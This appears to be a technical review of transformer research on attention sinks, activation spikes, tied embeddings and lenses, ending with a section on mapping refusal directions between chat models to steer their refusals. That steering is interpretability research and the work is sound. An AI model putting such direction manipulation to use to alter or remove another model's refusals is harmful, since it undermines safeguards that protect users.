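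The sandwich run is the weakest evidence for this, because a spike of 520 may still be large enough for the original route to work. If the other 4,095 coordinates have values of about 1, the vector has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the spike's axis, so RMSNorm would still return a nearly constant vector. With a spike of 92, the similarity would be 0.82. Sun and colleagues don't report the typical size of the other coordinates, so we can't tell how well the route still works in either run.

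DynamicTanh acts on each coordinate separately, so it can't turn spikes into a constant key the way a vector-wide norm can. With $\alpha=0.5$, gain 1 and bias 0, the two example vectors become (0.46, -0.76, 0.46, 1) and (-0.76, 0.46, 0.76, 1). The spike saturates at 1 without affecting the other coordinates, so the tokens stay distinct. Yet this model has the most sinks of the four, so sinks can arise without that mechanism. Sun and colleagues found that the model still uses the first token as a fixed reference point, but they didn't identify how.

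The same behaviour can persist under a new design while the mechanism behind it changes. Attention maps alone wouldn't show the difference, because the first token draws heavy attention in both cases. GPT-2 Medium also kept most of its sinks when researchers removed its LayerNorm by fine-tuning, but it had learned them with LayerNorm in place. Showing that sinks in a sandwich-norm model come from spikes would need a separate test, such as capping the first token's spike in the trained model and measuring how much attention the token loses. Running this test on all four 7B models would show directly which of them still use the spike.

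It's less clear what QK-norm contributes. Sun and colleagues take the drop to 92 as confirmation that spikes serve mainly to influence queries and keys. But their variant also removes the input norm from the values and the MLPs. A spike would then reach them at full size and could do damage, which might by itself keep spikes from forming. QK-norm alone is not enough to prevent spikes in a large model, since the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 adds it to ordinary pre-norm and still has spikes above 1,000.

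### Weight decay, head size and gates

Sun and colleagues also changed other settings of the pre-norm model, one at a time.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| 200 billion training tokens instead of 100 billion | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| Head dimension 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
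| Head dimension 8, with 512 heads instead of 32 | 10.7 | 11.0% | 1,205 |
| Input-dependent gate on each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Constant learned gate on each head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Loss only on positions from 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Without weight decay, the spike more than triples but sinks become less common. Sun and colleagues explain that once the spike dominates the normalized vector, further growth barely changes that vector. In a 4,096-coordinate vector whose other entries are about 1, raising the spike from 1,000 to 10,000 moves its normalized value only from 63.9 to 64.0. This explains why a larger spike doesn't produce more sinks, but not why sinks become less common.

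Small heads have few sinks. A head with only 8 dimensions has little room to keep the sink's key apart from ordinary keys, which also have to carry information about content. Reducing the head dimension also shrinks the whole attention block. The run with 512 heads is a fairer comparison because it has the same total size as the baseline, and its sink ratio is still only 11.0%.

The results with gates suggest that sinks let a head reduce its output. Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1, so a head with no useful output still has to attend somewhere. Sink tokens usually have small value vectors. If a head gives 90% of its attention to a token whose value vector is close to zero, its output shrinks to about a tenth of its usual size. A gate that multiplies the head's output by 0.1 has the same effect without a sink. When each head had a gate that depended on the current token's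 representation, sinks almost disappeared without increasing perplexity. Constant gates left most sinks in place, as expected if heads need to switch off for some tokens and not others.

The effect of gating also depends on where the gate is placed. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a gate on the values reduced the largest activation from 1,053 to 125 but left the first token with about 30% of the attention. Gating can therefore remove activation spikes with or without removing attention sinks.

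The last row of the table shows the reverse, with huge spikes and few sinks. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction. But they appear to have measured sinks on 64-token texts, and the loss in this run excluded the first 1,023 positions, so training put little pressure on how those tokens attend. Measuring attention from positions that the loss covered would test the claim better.

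### Seeds, tuning and training length

Sun and colleagues report one number per design and no repeated seeds. The differences in spike size are probably too large to be noise, but the gap between sink ratios of 46.0% and 44.7% could easily be noise. Doubling the training tokens changed the sink ratio by 17 percentage points and halved the spike, so a ranking of designs at 100 billion tokens might not hold for released models, which are trained for much longer. The paper's text also gives the training length as 100 billion tokens, but the listed settings of 5,000 steps with 2 million tokens each come to 10 billion.

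All four designs used a training recipe developed for pre-norm models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compared pre-norm with post-norm over hundreds of configurations and found post-norm harder to tune throughout, so a shared recipe can put an alternative at a disadvantage. The alternatives here still matched or beat pre-norm, and tuning them separately could only improve their perplexity. It could also change their spikes and sinks, since both varied with the learning rate.

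Sandwich norm has had mixed results in other architectures. In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026), it was the only change that improved on the baseline, lowering loss by 0.009, compared with about 0.03 in Sun and colleagues' model. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), which studies language models that pass their input through the same block repeatedly, sandwich norm failed because gradients vanished.

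### Spikes as a response to sinks

Sun and colleagues explain how spikes lead to sinks. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) argue that sinks also influence spikes during training. They start with the spikes' size, which is puzzling because pre-norm blocks take only normalized vectors as input, so the size hardly affects their output, though it does matter in the backward pass.

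If $a_{ts}$ is the attention that token $t$ pays to token $s$, and $g_t$ is the gradient with respect to the head's output at $t$, then the gradient with respect to the value vector at $s$ is

$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal L=\sum_{t\ge s}a_{ts}\,g_t$$

Suppose 1,000 later tokens have the same gradient, and each gives half of its attention to the first token and 0.1% to an ordinary token. The first token's value then receives 500 times that gradient, while the ordinary token's value receives a gradient equal to that of a single later token. In released models, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens.

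RMSNorm can reduce this pressure. It divides a vector by its root mean square, so the gradient that passes back through it shrinks by the same factor. If the first token's vector becomes 100 times as long, the gradient that reaches earlier layers through the norm becomes 100 times smaller. Chen and colleagues therefore think that spikes develop during training in response to sinks and regulate the gradient.

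They tested this by training models that multiply each value vector $v$ by

$$\frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2+C}$$

where $C$ is a learned constant for each head. The factor is small for sink tokens because their values are short, so it weakens the gradient there. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, the first token's gradient fell from about 40 times that of other early tokens to 5.6 times. Spikes shrank markedly while sinks remained strong, and a model with 1 billion parameters gave the same result.

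This change also alters the forward pass, so Chen and colleagues trained a control that applied the factor only to the gradients and left the forward pass as in an ordinary model. Again, spikes shrank and sinks remained. This control is better evidence about the cause of spikes than the norm comparisons, because changing the norm alters both the forward and backward passes.

The two accounts can be reconciled. A spike of several hundred can already make the normalized vector almost constant, so making keys doesn't explain why spikes reach several thousand. Pressure from gradients could explain the excess, and it suggests another reason why gates reduce spikes. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) shows that a gate after attention weakens each later token's contribution to the gradient at the sink, even if the attention weights stay the same.

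*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, also from ICML 2026, proposes that, in the forward pass, sinks limit how much ordinary tokens mix with one another, and spikes limit how much the sink token mixes with the rest. When the researchers suppressed the spikes entirely, removing the sink token's value vector brought the sinks back. This suggests that a head can attend heavily to the first token as long as doing so adds almost nothing to its output, and that a spike is one way to ensure this.

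*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* traces sinks to spikes in models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. This finding is compatible with the retraining results, because a model that has spikes may use them to form sinks even if it could have learned to form sinks without spikes.

### Whether training needs outliers

In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude that the rescaling performed by outliers is essential for transformer training. This seems to contradict Sun and colleagues. But much of their evidence concerns residual sinks, their term for coordinates with large values at nearly every token, whereas massive activations appear at only a few tokens.

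Residual sinks work much like confidence neurons, but they act at the normalization layers inside the network. They increase the divisor, which shrinks the other coordinates, while a small gain limits their own contribution. In one of Qiu and colleagues' models, the coordinate with the residual sink had a gain as low as 0.004, while most gains were close to 1.

The models have 2 billion parameters and were trained on 120 billion tokens. The model in the first row of the table has ordinary attention and RMSNorm.

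| Design | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Stream values capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Stream values capped at 100 | – | diverged |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, values capped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and gated RMSNorm | 430 | 1.951 |
| DynamicTanh | 73 | 2.216 |
| DynamicTanh with gated attention | 32 | 2.041 |
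| DynamicTanh with both kinds of gate | 53 | 1.969 |

Capping the outliers at 100 severely degraded the baseline, but a model with gated attention tolerated a cap of 10 with almost no loss in performance. Adding gates to the normalization layers as well reduced the outliers and improved the result. The models seem to need some way to rescale their vectors, and they use outliers when the design provides no other. Sun and colleagues' gated models fit this interpretation.

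The results for DynamicTanh conflict. It raised the loss by 0.252 in Qiu and colleagues' experiment, a 29% increase in perplexity, but slightly lowered perplexity in Sun and colleagues' 7B model. The learning rates may explain much of this. Qiu and colleagues trained their baseline at 0.0043, but plain DynamicTanh converged only at 0.0005, the lowest rate they tried. They don't report how RMSNorm performs at that rate, so the 0.252 gap combines the effect of changing the norm with the effect of lowering the learning rate. Sun and colleagues used 0.0003 for every design, and their pre-norm model did about as well at that rate as at any higher rate they tested. DynamicTanh may be adequate at low learning rates and fail at high ones. If so, "essential" would mean that normalization is needed for stability at high learning rates, not for learning language.

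*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) also argues that spikes have a function. Vemula split the residual stream into a scratch stream that blocks can overwrite and a protected stream from which the model reads its answer. If spikes arise only because a single stream has to do both jobs, the protected stream shouldn't have them. But outliers still appeared there in models with 160 and 290 million parameters, and their values on the first token were about three times their average over all tokens.

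This is weak evidence that models need spikes. The protected stream accumulates transformed copies of the scratch stream, and the transformation initially copies its input exactly, so an outlier in one stream will tend to appear in the other. Both streams had the outlier in the same coordinate. In the standard 290M model, the largest coordinate was no larger on the first token than elsewhere, so it doesn't show the usual first-token spike that the new design was supposed to remove. Vemula trained each design with only one seed and didn't measure attention sinks. The experiment includes a cleaner test of QK-norm, which Vemula added to an otherwise unchanged pre-norm model. The ratio of the largest coordinate to the median one fell from 28.3 to 6.8, so QK-norm can reduce outliers in small models even though Qwen3 still has them.

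### How spikes grow during training

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) followed spikes through training in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*. They trained small models, most with 51 million parameters, and examined saved checkpoints of Pythia. Spikes usually grow early, peak and then decline slightly. The peak size was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight decay, so cutting the decay to a quarter roughly doubles the peak. Without decay, they saw no peak before training ended.

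This agrees with the 7B runs, where turning off weight decay tripled the spike. It could also explain why the spike was smaller after 200 billion tokens than after 100 billion, if the longer run had passed its peak. A single measurement at the end of training can't show whether a design prevents spikes or changes when they peak.

McClendon and colleagues state that weight decay causes the decline, but their most direct experiment supports this more clearly for the typical coordinate than for the spike. When training resumed from a checkpoint near the peak, the median size of the first token's coordinates kept rising without decay and fell by 11% with decay at a constant learning rate. With decay at that constant rate, the spike levelled off but did not fall. It did fall under the normal schedule, but shrinking weights don't explain this, because the weights that write the spike kept growing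 as it fell. They leave the cause open.

They also found that the gradient depends on the length of the whole vector, as Chen and colleagues' theory predicts. Removing the largest coordinate of the 51M model's sink token changed the vector's root mean square by only about 5%, because other coordinates were also large. In Pythia-410M, partway through training, removing any one of the three main spike coordinates reduced attention to the sink by 0.004 to 0.015. Removing all three reduced it by 0.08, more than the sum of the separate effects. A researcher who ablates them one at a time could wrongly conclude that the spike has almost no effect on the sink.

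Which coordinates spike depends on the random seed. Three versions of Pythia-410M that differed only in their seeds had no top-three coordinates in common, as we would expect from the permutation symmetry of the residual stream. But the number of spike coordinates, the layer where the spike first appears and the position of the sink token also varied between seeds, which relabelling coordinates can't explain. So when we compare architectures, some of the variation we attribute to the norm could come from the seed.

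### Experiments that could separate the accounts

Every account predicts that DynamicTanh will suppress spikes. DynamicTanh has no divisor, so a spike can't create a constant key, rescale other coordinates or reduce their gradients. Removing normalization therefore can't show which of these effects makes training produce spikes.

A better experiment would leave RMSNorm's forward pass alone and change only its gradient. In the backward pass, the average root mean square over ordinary tokens would replace each token's own. A spike would still make the key constant and rescale the other coordinates, but it would no longer reduce the gradient. Spikes should then stay small if they grow mainly because they reduce the gradient, and reach their usual size if they grow because of their effects in the forward pass. The first token's gradient might become large enough to destabilize training, but scaling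 it down by a fixed factor would solve this without encouraging spikes to grow.

To address the disagreement over DynamicTanh, researchers would instead train models of one size with RMSNorm and with DynamicTanh, each with and without gates, using the best learning rate for every combination. If outlier-driven rescaling is essential, DynamicTanh without gates should remain clearly worse than RMSNorm even at its best learning rate, and adding gates should close most of the gap. If DynamicTanh catches up once both norms use a low learning rate, RMSNorm's advantage is that it tolerates higher ones. Both experiments would need several seeds per design and measurements throughout training, because a spike's final size depends on when training stops.

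## Tied and untied embeddings compared across released models

Researchers have retrained large models with different norms, but most evidence on tied embeddings comes from comparing released models that also differ in other ways. Algebra is a firmer starting point because it shows that tying limits what the direct path from the input token to the logits can compute.

### What tying forces on the direct path

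Without the final norm, a tied model's direct path gives "Francisco" after "San" the same score as "San" after "Francisco". To include the norm, let $e_i$ be the embedding of the current token $i$, $u_j$ the unembedding column for a candidate next token $j$, and $r$ the root mean square of the whole final vector. In an RMSNorm model, the embedding contributes

$$D_{ij}=\frac{1}{r}\sum_k \gamma_k\,(e_i)_k\,(u_j)_k$$

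to the logit of $j$. Tying sets $u_j=e_j$, so swapping $i$ and $j$ still leaves the sum unchanged. The two scores can differ only because the divisor $r$ varies between positions.

A tied model with no blocks and a constant $r$ shows how restrictive this is. It gives token $j$ the probability $P(j|i)=e^{D_{ij}}/Z_i$, where $Z_i$ is the sum in the softmax. Since $D_{ij}=D_{ji}$,

$$Z_i\,P(j|i)=Z_j\,P(i|j)$$

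In a long text sampled from this model, "San Francisco" and "Francisco San" would be equally common. Adding a fixed bonus for each candidate token, as a LayerNorm bias does, makes some tokens more frequent but doesn't favour either order.

The direct path of a tied model also tends to predict the current token. Suppose the embeddings are (2, 1) for "San" and (1, 2) for "Francisco", and ignore normalization. After "San", the direct path gives "Francisco" a score of 4 and "San" a score of 5, because a vector's dot product with itself is its squared length. A block can correct this by adding (-2, 3) whenever the current token is "San". The residual stream becomes (0, 4), and the scores change to 8 for "Francisco" and 4 for "San".

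An untied model doesn't need the block. If "San" has input vector (1, 0) and output vector (0, -1), and "Francisco" has input vector (0, 1) and output vector (3, 0), then "Francisco" scores 3 after "San", while "San" scores -1 after "Francisco". In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the direct path as a natural place for bigram statistics, which record how often one token directly follows another. They give the example of "Obama" after "Barack", and conclude that we shouldn't expect the unembedding to invert the embedding.

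Untied models don't seem to make much use of their freedom to represent word order in the direct path from embedding to unembedding. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) removed all the blocks from several models and compared the remaining predictions with those of a bigram model. The correlation between their surprisals (negative log-probabilities) was 0.31 for Pythia-160M and 0.63 for Pythia-1B, both untied. It was 0.68 for a retrained GPT-2 small, which presumably has tied embeddings like the original. A tied direct path can hardly represent word order, so much of this correlation probably comes from token frequency.

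Adding back about 10 million block parameters, many of them in the first MLP, raised the correlation above 0.95 in every model. In both families, the first layer turned vectors that represent the current token into vectors closer to the next-token prediction. Pythia could store more of the word order in its separate embedding and unembedding matrices, but like GPT-2, it still relies heavily on its first MLP for this.

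### Which role shapes the shared matrix

A shared matrix has to represent tokens for the first block and also distinguish between candidate tokens at the output. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, worked out how each role changes the matrix in recurrent networks, an older design. If $h$ is the final vector, $p_k$ the predicted probability of token $k$ and $o$ the correct next token, the output role gives row $k$ the gradient

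$$(p_k-\mathbf 1[k=o])\,h$$

where the bracket equals 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Every row therefore receives an output gradient at every position, whereas the input role changes only the row of the current token. This argument is strongest for rare tokens, because a large modern training batch contains most common tokens many times.

Press and Wolf then compared the similarities between pairs of words in each matrix. In their larger network, the similarities in the tied matrix had a rank correlation of 0.77 with those in the untied output matrix and 0.45 with those in the untied input matrix.

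In March 2026, Lopardo and colleagues reported the same pattern in transformers. They compared a tied release of OLMo-1B with an untied one, and the tied GPT-Neo-2.7B with the untied Pythia-2.8B. (*A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* lists GPT-Neo as untied, but *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) also describes it as tied, and adds that folding makes its two matrices look different.) Separately trained models use different coordinates, so the researchers first fitted a map from one matrix to the other, then averaged the cosine similarity over corresponding tokens.

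| Matrices compared | Rotation | Any linear map |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo: untied output and tied | 0.669 | 0.719 |
| OLMo: untied input and tied | 0.420 | 0.525 |
| OLMo: untied input and untied output | 0.440 | 0.574 |
| Pythia output and GPT-Neo | 0.507 | 0.637 |
| Pythia input and GPT-Neo | 0.376 | 0.507 |
| Pythia input and Pythia output | 0.456 | 0.518 |

In both pairs of models, the tied matrix resembles the untied model's output matrix more than its input matrix. The embeddings of Qwen3-4B (tied) and Qwen3-8B (untied) have different dimensions, so Lopardo's team compared each token's ten nearest neighbours in each matrix. The tied matrix shared 71% of these neighbours with the untied output matrix and 37% with the untied input matrix. For GPT-Neo and Pythia, the overlaps were only 41% and 37%, respectively.

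These comparisons are observational, and the models also differ in ways other than tying. The two OLMo models were trained on different versions of their dataset, the Qwen3 models differ in size, and GPT-Neo and Pythia have different vocabularies. The input matrix may also score lower for a reason unrelated to tying. After 20,000 training steps, the untied OLMo's input vectors still had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with their random starting values, compared with 0.56 for its output vectors, and leftover randomness lowers a matrix's similarity to any other matrix. Comparing the input matrices of two separately trained untied models would show how high the score can go.

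Some structure appears with or without tying. *Kronecker Embeddings* found that tokens cluster by typographic features in both tied and untied models.

### What changing the gradients shows

Lopardo and colleagues also trained tied OLMo-1B models from scratch and measured the gradients from the embedding matrix's input and output roles separately. Over the first 1,000 steps, the output role contributed about 70% of the total gradient norm. They multiplied the input gradients by five in one run, left them unscaled in another, and stopped both after 10,000 steps, or 20 billion tokens. This experiment is better evidence of cause than the comparison of released models, because the two runs differed only in the scaling.

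| Training run | Similarity to untied input | Similarity to untied output | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tied model | 0.216 | 0.384 | 35.7 |
| Input gradients multiplied by five | 0.222 | 0.369 | 36.6 |

Both similarities moved in the predicted direction, but only slightly. If the input role still supplied 30% of the gradient before scaling, multiplying its gradient by five would raise its share to about two thirds. Yet the gap between the two similarities shrank from 0.168 to 0.147, about an eighth. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradient balance determines which role dominates, but only a larger shift would show that this balance is the main factor. The tied matrix might resemble an output matrix mostly because the blocks can adapt to many kinds of input vectors, while the logits depend directly on the output vectors.

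Each setting had only one run, so chance could also explain a change this small. Shorter runs with factors of two and ten gave changes of 0.007 or less, none in the wrong direction.

The experiment also doesn't test whether untying improves a model. Lopardo and colleagues recommend untying when the parameter budget allows. They cite an earlier multilingual experiment in which untying raised the average benchmark score from 62.3 to 62.7. But *on'ona* (2026), which proposes a model with two tied tables, cites a 400-million-parameter experiment in which the untied model did worse than the tied one. Tying also improved Press and Wolf's larger recurrent network, lowering its test perplexity from 78.4 to 74.3.

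### The tuned-lens gap

To see whether tying affects early layers, Lopardo's team trained tuned lenses on all three pairs and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final output. The divergence is zero when the two agree. At 9 bits, the lens gives a token sampled from the model's output about 1/500 of the probability the model gives it, on geometric average.

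| Pair | Tied, at the input | Untied, at the input |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, two releases | 9.2 bits | 7.0 bits |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B and Pythia-2.8B | about 17 bits | about 7 bits |
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | about 25 bits | about 12 bits |

In the last two pairs, the curves started to converge around layer 10. Lopardo and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the first layers of a tied model contribute less effectively, though they acknowledge later layers might compensate.

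The two largest values suggest that the lenses had not finished training. GPT-Neo's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a uniform guess would have a divergence of at most 15.6 bits. Qwen3's has about 152,000, which raises the limit to 17.2 bits. Lenses at 17 and 25 bits are therefore worse than a uniform guess. A lens that ignored its input and always favoured common words would probably also do better than they do.

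Tying could slow a lens's training without making the early layers any less useful. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) initialize each lens as the identity map, so that it starts as a logit lens, and train it for 250 steps. At the input of a tied model, such a lens tends to predict the current token confidently at first, and training has to undo that. Lopardo and colleagues trained the lenses in each pair for the same number of steps. If they also started from the identity, part of the gap could come from the tied model's worse starting point.

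Chang and Bergen's results also suggest that tied embeddings needn't be hard to translate. They fitted a linear map from the input embeddings to next-token predictions. Its correlation with bigram surprisals was 0.92 in the retrained GPT-2 small, close to the 0.94 in Pythia-1B and far above the 0.62 in Pythia-160M. Training the OLMo lenses until their loss stopped falling would show how much of the 2.2-bit gap remains. Lopardo and colleagues report no tuned-lens results for the models with scaled gradients, so no experiment yet links the gradient imbalance to the gap.

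### Reading predictions in early layers

Tying affects the logit lens more because the lens applies the unembedding without correction. In a tied model, a token's input and output vectors are identical, so their cosine similarity is 1. Lopardo and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.012 in OLMo and -0.001 in Pythia, both untied. The current token's embedding therefore adds a lot to that token's own logit in a tied model and, on average, almost nothing in these untied ones.

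Tied embeddings can make a prediction look as if it forms late, because the current token's embedding can raise that token's own logit. Suppose the blocks up to layer 10 of a tied model have raised the correct next token's logit by 8, but the current token's embedding still adds 10 to its own logit. The logit lens at layer 10 then returns the current token. In an untied model whose blocks have raised the correct next token's logit by the same amount, it returns the correct next token. A researcher who compared the two would conclude that the tied model forms its prediction later, although the difference comes only from the direct path between the embedding and the unembedding.

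Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, two models with tied embeddings, the logit lens often ranked the input token first. Tying can't be the only cause of the lens's failures, because the lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, which is also tied. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens is instead biased toward particular tokens, by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. GPT-Neo's embeddings all share a large offset, which may contribute to this bias.

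To check for the effect, a researcher can subtract the current token's embedding from the stream before applying the lens. If the correct prediction then appears several layers earlier, the embedding was hiding it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that deleting the embedding from GPT-2 Small's stream just after the first MLP slightly lowered the loss, from 3.047 to 3.044, so the later layers hardly depend on it. In other models, a researcher should confirm this first, because later blocks may still read the embedding or cancel it.

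The tuned lens can have the opposite problem and show a prediction too early. Its learned matrix doesn't have to be symmetric, so it can supply word order that the model's blocks haven't added yet. Chang and Bergen warn that a lens which extracts bigram predictions from raw embeddings may report "intermediate predictions" that the model never makes.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied tuned lenses to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. At Pythia's first layer, the ten most common tokens made up over 75% of the top predictions, compared with about a third at the output. Later layers changed roughly 80% of these early predictions. They conclude that models first guess common words, then refine the guess. A tuned lens would also favour common words when a layer holds little information about the next token, because it is trained to make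 the best available guess. Only GPT-2 XL has tied embeddings, so the pattern doesn't depend on tying, but the exact layer where a prediction appears could depend on it.

Their activation patching is better evidence because it doesn't use a lens. They copied the residual stream from a sentiment question into a multiple-choice question at the same layer. Pythia still answered with a letter from A to D after an early patch, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a late one. The switch occurred near the layer the tuned lens had suggested. To show that a tied model settles on answers later than an untied one, researchers would need to compare them this way.

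### Pseudo-Inverse Tying

In February 2026, Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Weight Tying*, proposed a stricter form of tying that makes the output matrix undo the input matrix. Pseudo-Inverse Tying builds both from a shared table $Z$, with one row per token, and an invertible symmetric matrix $T$:

$$W_E=ZT^{-1},\qquad W_U=TZ^\top,\qquad Z^\top Z=I$$

Therefore, $W_UW_E=TZ^\top ZT^{-1}=I$. If we turn a hidden vector into logits and sum the token embeddings weighted by those logits, we get the original vector back. Ordinary tying gives $W_E^\top W_E$ instead, which usually distorts the vector.

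The direct path multiplies the matrices in the other order, which gives the symmetric matrix $W_EW_U=ZT^{-1}TZ^\top=ZZ^\top$. With Pseudo-Inverse Tying, the direct path therefore still can't distinguish the order of two tokens, and the blocks must do so, unless an uneven gain in the final norm stops $T$ from cancelling.

Gu and colleagues compared it with ordinary tying in models they trained further from a released checkpoint and in models they trained from scratch. The table gives the final perplexity on the training data.

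| Model | Training | Ordinary tying | Pseudo-Inverse Tying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4 350M base | continued | 32.5 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B base | continued | 34.0 | 28.1 |
| Cerebras-GPT 256M | continued | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Cerebras-GPT 590M | continued | 33.9 | 41.0 |
| Cerebras-GPT 1.3B | continued | 20.6 | 16.8 |
| Llama-like 0.3B | from scratch | 17.7 | 50.2 |
| Llama-like 0.6B | from scratch | 36.6 | 56.1 |
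| Llama-like 1.2B | from scratch | 18.3 | 65.0 |

They suggest that the constraint is too strict for a model that starts from random weights. But by default they also freeze $Z$ after initialization, so the models trained from scratch have random token vectors that they can adjust only through $T$. Similar words can't acquire similar vectors, which alone could explain the poor results. Freezing might also explain some of the gains in continued training, because it protects the embeddings from large early updates, and the loss of the ordinary tied model rose at first. An ordinary tied model with frozen embeddings would be a useful control.

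Gu and colleagues also report that the input and output sides of ordinary tied models drift apart, with a cosine distance of up to 0.12. They measure this distance between a basis extracted from the embedding and another extracted from the transposed unembedding. In a tied model those two matrices are the same, so the distance should be zero. They don't explain the discrepancy, and until someone does, the measurement isn't good evidence of drift.

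They argue that their method gives the logit lens a more stable basis, but they don't test the lens on either kind of model. At the input layer, the lens would probably still return the current token, because the largest entries of $ZZ^\top$ tend to lie on the diagonal.

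## Carrying findings from one model to another

Comparing a tied model with an untied one shows how the two differ. Researchers who have found something in one model often want to know the opposite, whether it also holds in another. The answer depends on the kind of finding. If a model refuses certain requests, for example, four things about its refusals might carry over to a second model:

| What might carry over | What it would mean |
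|---|---|
| Concept | the second model also distinguishes requests to refuse from other requests |
| Direction | a learned map turns the first model's refusal direction into one that works in the second |
| Location | the distinction appears at a similar depth or in the same kind of component |
| Circuit | corresponding heads and MLPs compute it in the same way |

Two models can share a concept but represent it at different depths or compute it with different heads. A researcher also can't copy a direction unchanged from one model to another, because separately trained models use different coordinates, and relabelling the coordinates isn't enough to align them.

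### Maps between residual streams

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, carried directions between 11 chat models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. They ran a source model and a target model on the same prompts, recorded the residual stream at the last token, and rescaled each vector to length 1. They then fitted a linear map from source to target by ridge regression:

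$$W=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

The rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the source and target vectors for each prompt, with the averages subtracted, and the penalty $\lambda$ keeps the map's weights small. Fitting the map requires no labels.

The researchers passed the source's refusal direction through the map and measured how often it made the target refuse harmless requests. Recovery compares this with the effect of the target's own refusal direction:

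$$R=\frac{E_{\text{carried}}-E_0}{E_{\text{native}}-E_0}$$

where $E_0$ is the refusal rate without any intervention. If a target normally refuses 2% of harmless requests, 82% with its own direction and 42% with the carried one, recovery is 50%. All 11 models served as sources and ten as targets, which gives 100 pairs. Mistral 7B rarely refused even harmful requests, so the researchers excluded it as a target.

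They also carried over a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers, and tested it on ARC (school science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions). The table gives average recovery. A negative number means answers chosen using the carried direction were less accurate than the target model's answers without it.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA |
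|---|---|---|---|
| General questions from nine domains | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| General questions and task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% |
| General questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% |
| Arithmetic word problems only | 2% | -66% | 15% |

Sixteen harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough to recover 102% of the refusal effect, and hundreds more made no difference. Random directions recovered at most 1%, whether the researchers drew them in the target or carried them over from the source. The targets therefore weren't refusing just because something disturbed their residual streams.

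The choice of prompts matters because a map fitted by ridge regression carries over only differences that occur in its training data. Armstrong and colleagues measure this with a coverage score, the fraction of a direction's length that remains after multiplying it by $(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top X$. Suppose $\lambda=1$, and the squared training values add up to 99 along one coordinate and 0 along another. The direction (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.594, 0), so its coverage is 0.59. In their experiments, maps with a coverage of at least 0.95 for the refusal direction recovered 99% of the effect on average, and maps below 0.8 recovered 4%.

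The general map covers refusal at 0.88 but the ARC direction at only 0.58, although its training prompts include 600 ARC questions. The ARC direction compares candidate answers, and those prompts contain only the questions. If the two models correspond linearly on the relevant prompts, the angle $\theta$ between the carried and native directions satisfies, apart from noise,

$$\sin\theta\le\kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

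where $c$ is the coverage and $\kappa\ge1$ depends on the pair of models. Even with $\kappa=1$, the bound allows an error of 28 degrees at a coverage of 0.88. At 0.995, which the map reaches with task prompts, it allows 6 degrees.

The 102% is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than the 54%. A flexible map fitted to harmful and harmless prompts can learn to match the source's refusal direction to a difference in the target, even if the two models have little else in common. Armstrong and colleagues used the same 32 prompts, sorted into harmful and harmless, to build the target's own direction from scratch, with 97% recovery. They didn't choose the general questions to contain this contrast, so the 54% depends more on structure that the models share.

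Directions transferred between models that differed in norm placement or in whether their embeddings were tied. Gemma 2 uses sandwich norm and the other models use pre-norm, but average recovery with task prompts was at least 97% for every target. The refusal direction transferred at 101% from Llama 3.2 1B, which has tied embeddings, to Llama 3.1 70B, which has untied ones, and at 96% in reverse.

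Some transfers went badly. With the general map, recovery averaged 81% when Gemma 2 2B was the target but only 12% for Qwen2.5-7B. Norm placement probably doesn't explain the gap, because Qwen2.5-7B uses pre-norm like most of the sources. Even with task prompts, recovery for ARC directions from the two smallest sources ranged from -25% to 89%. The weakest of the 500 refusal runs with 32 task prompts recovered 44%.

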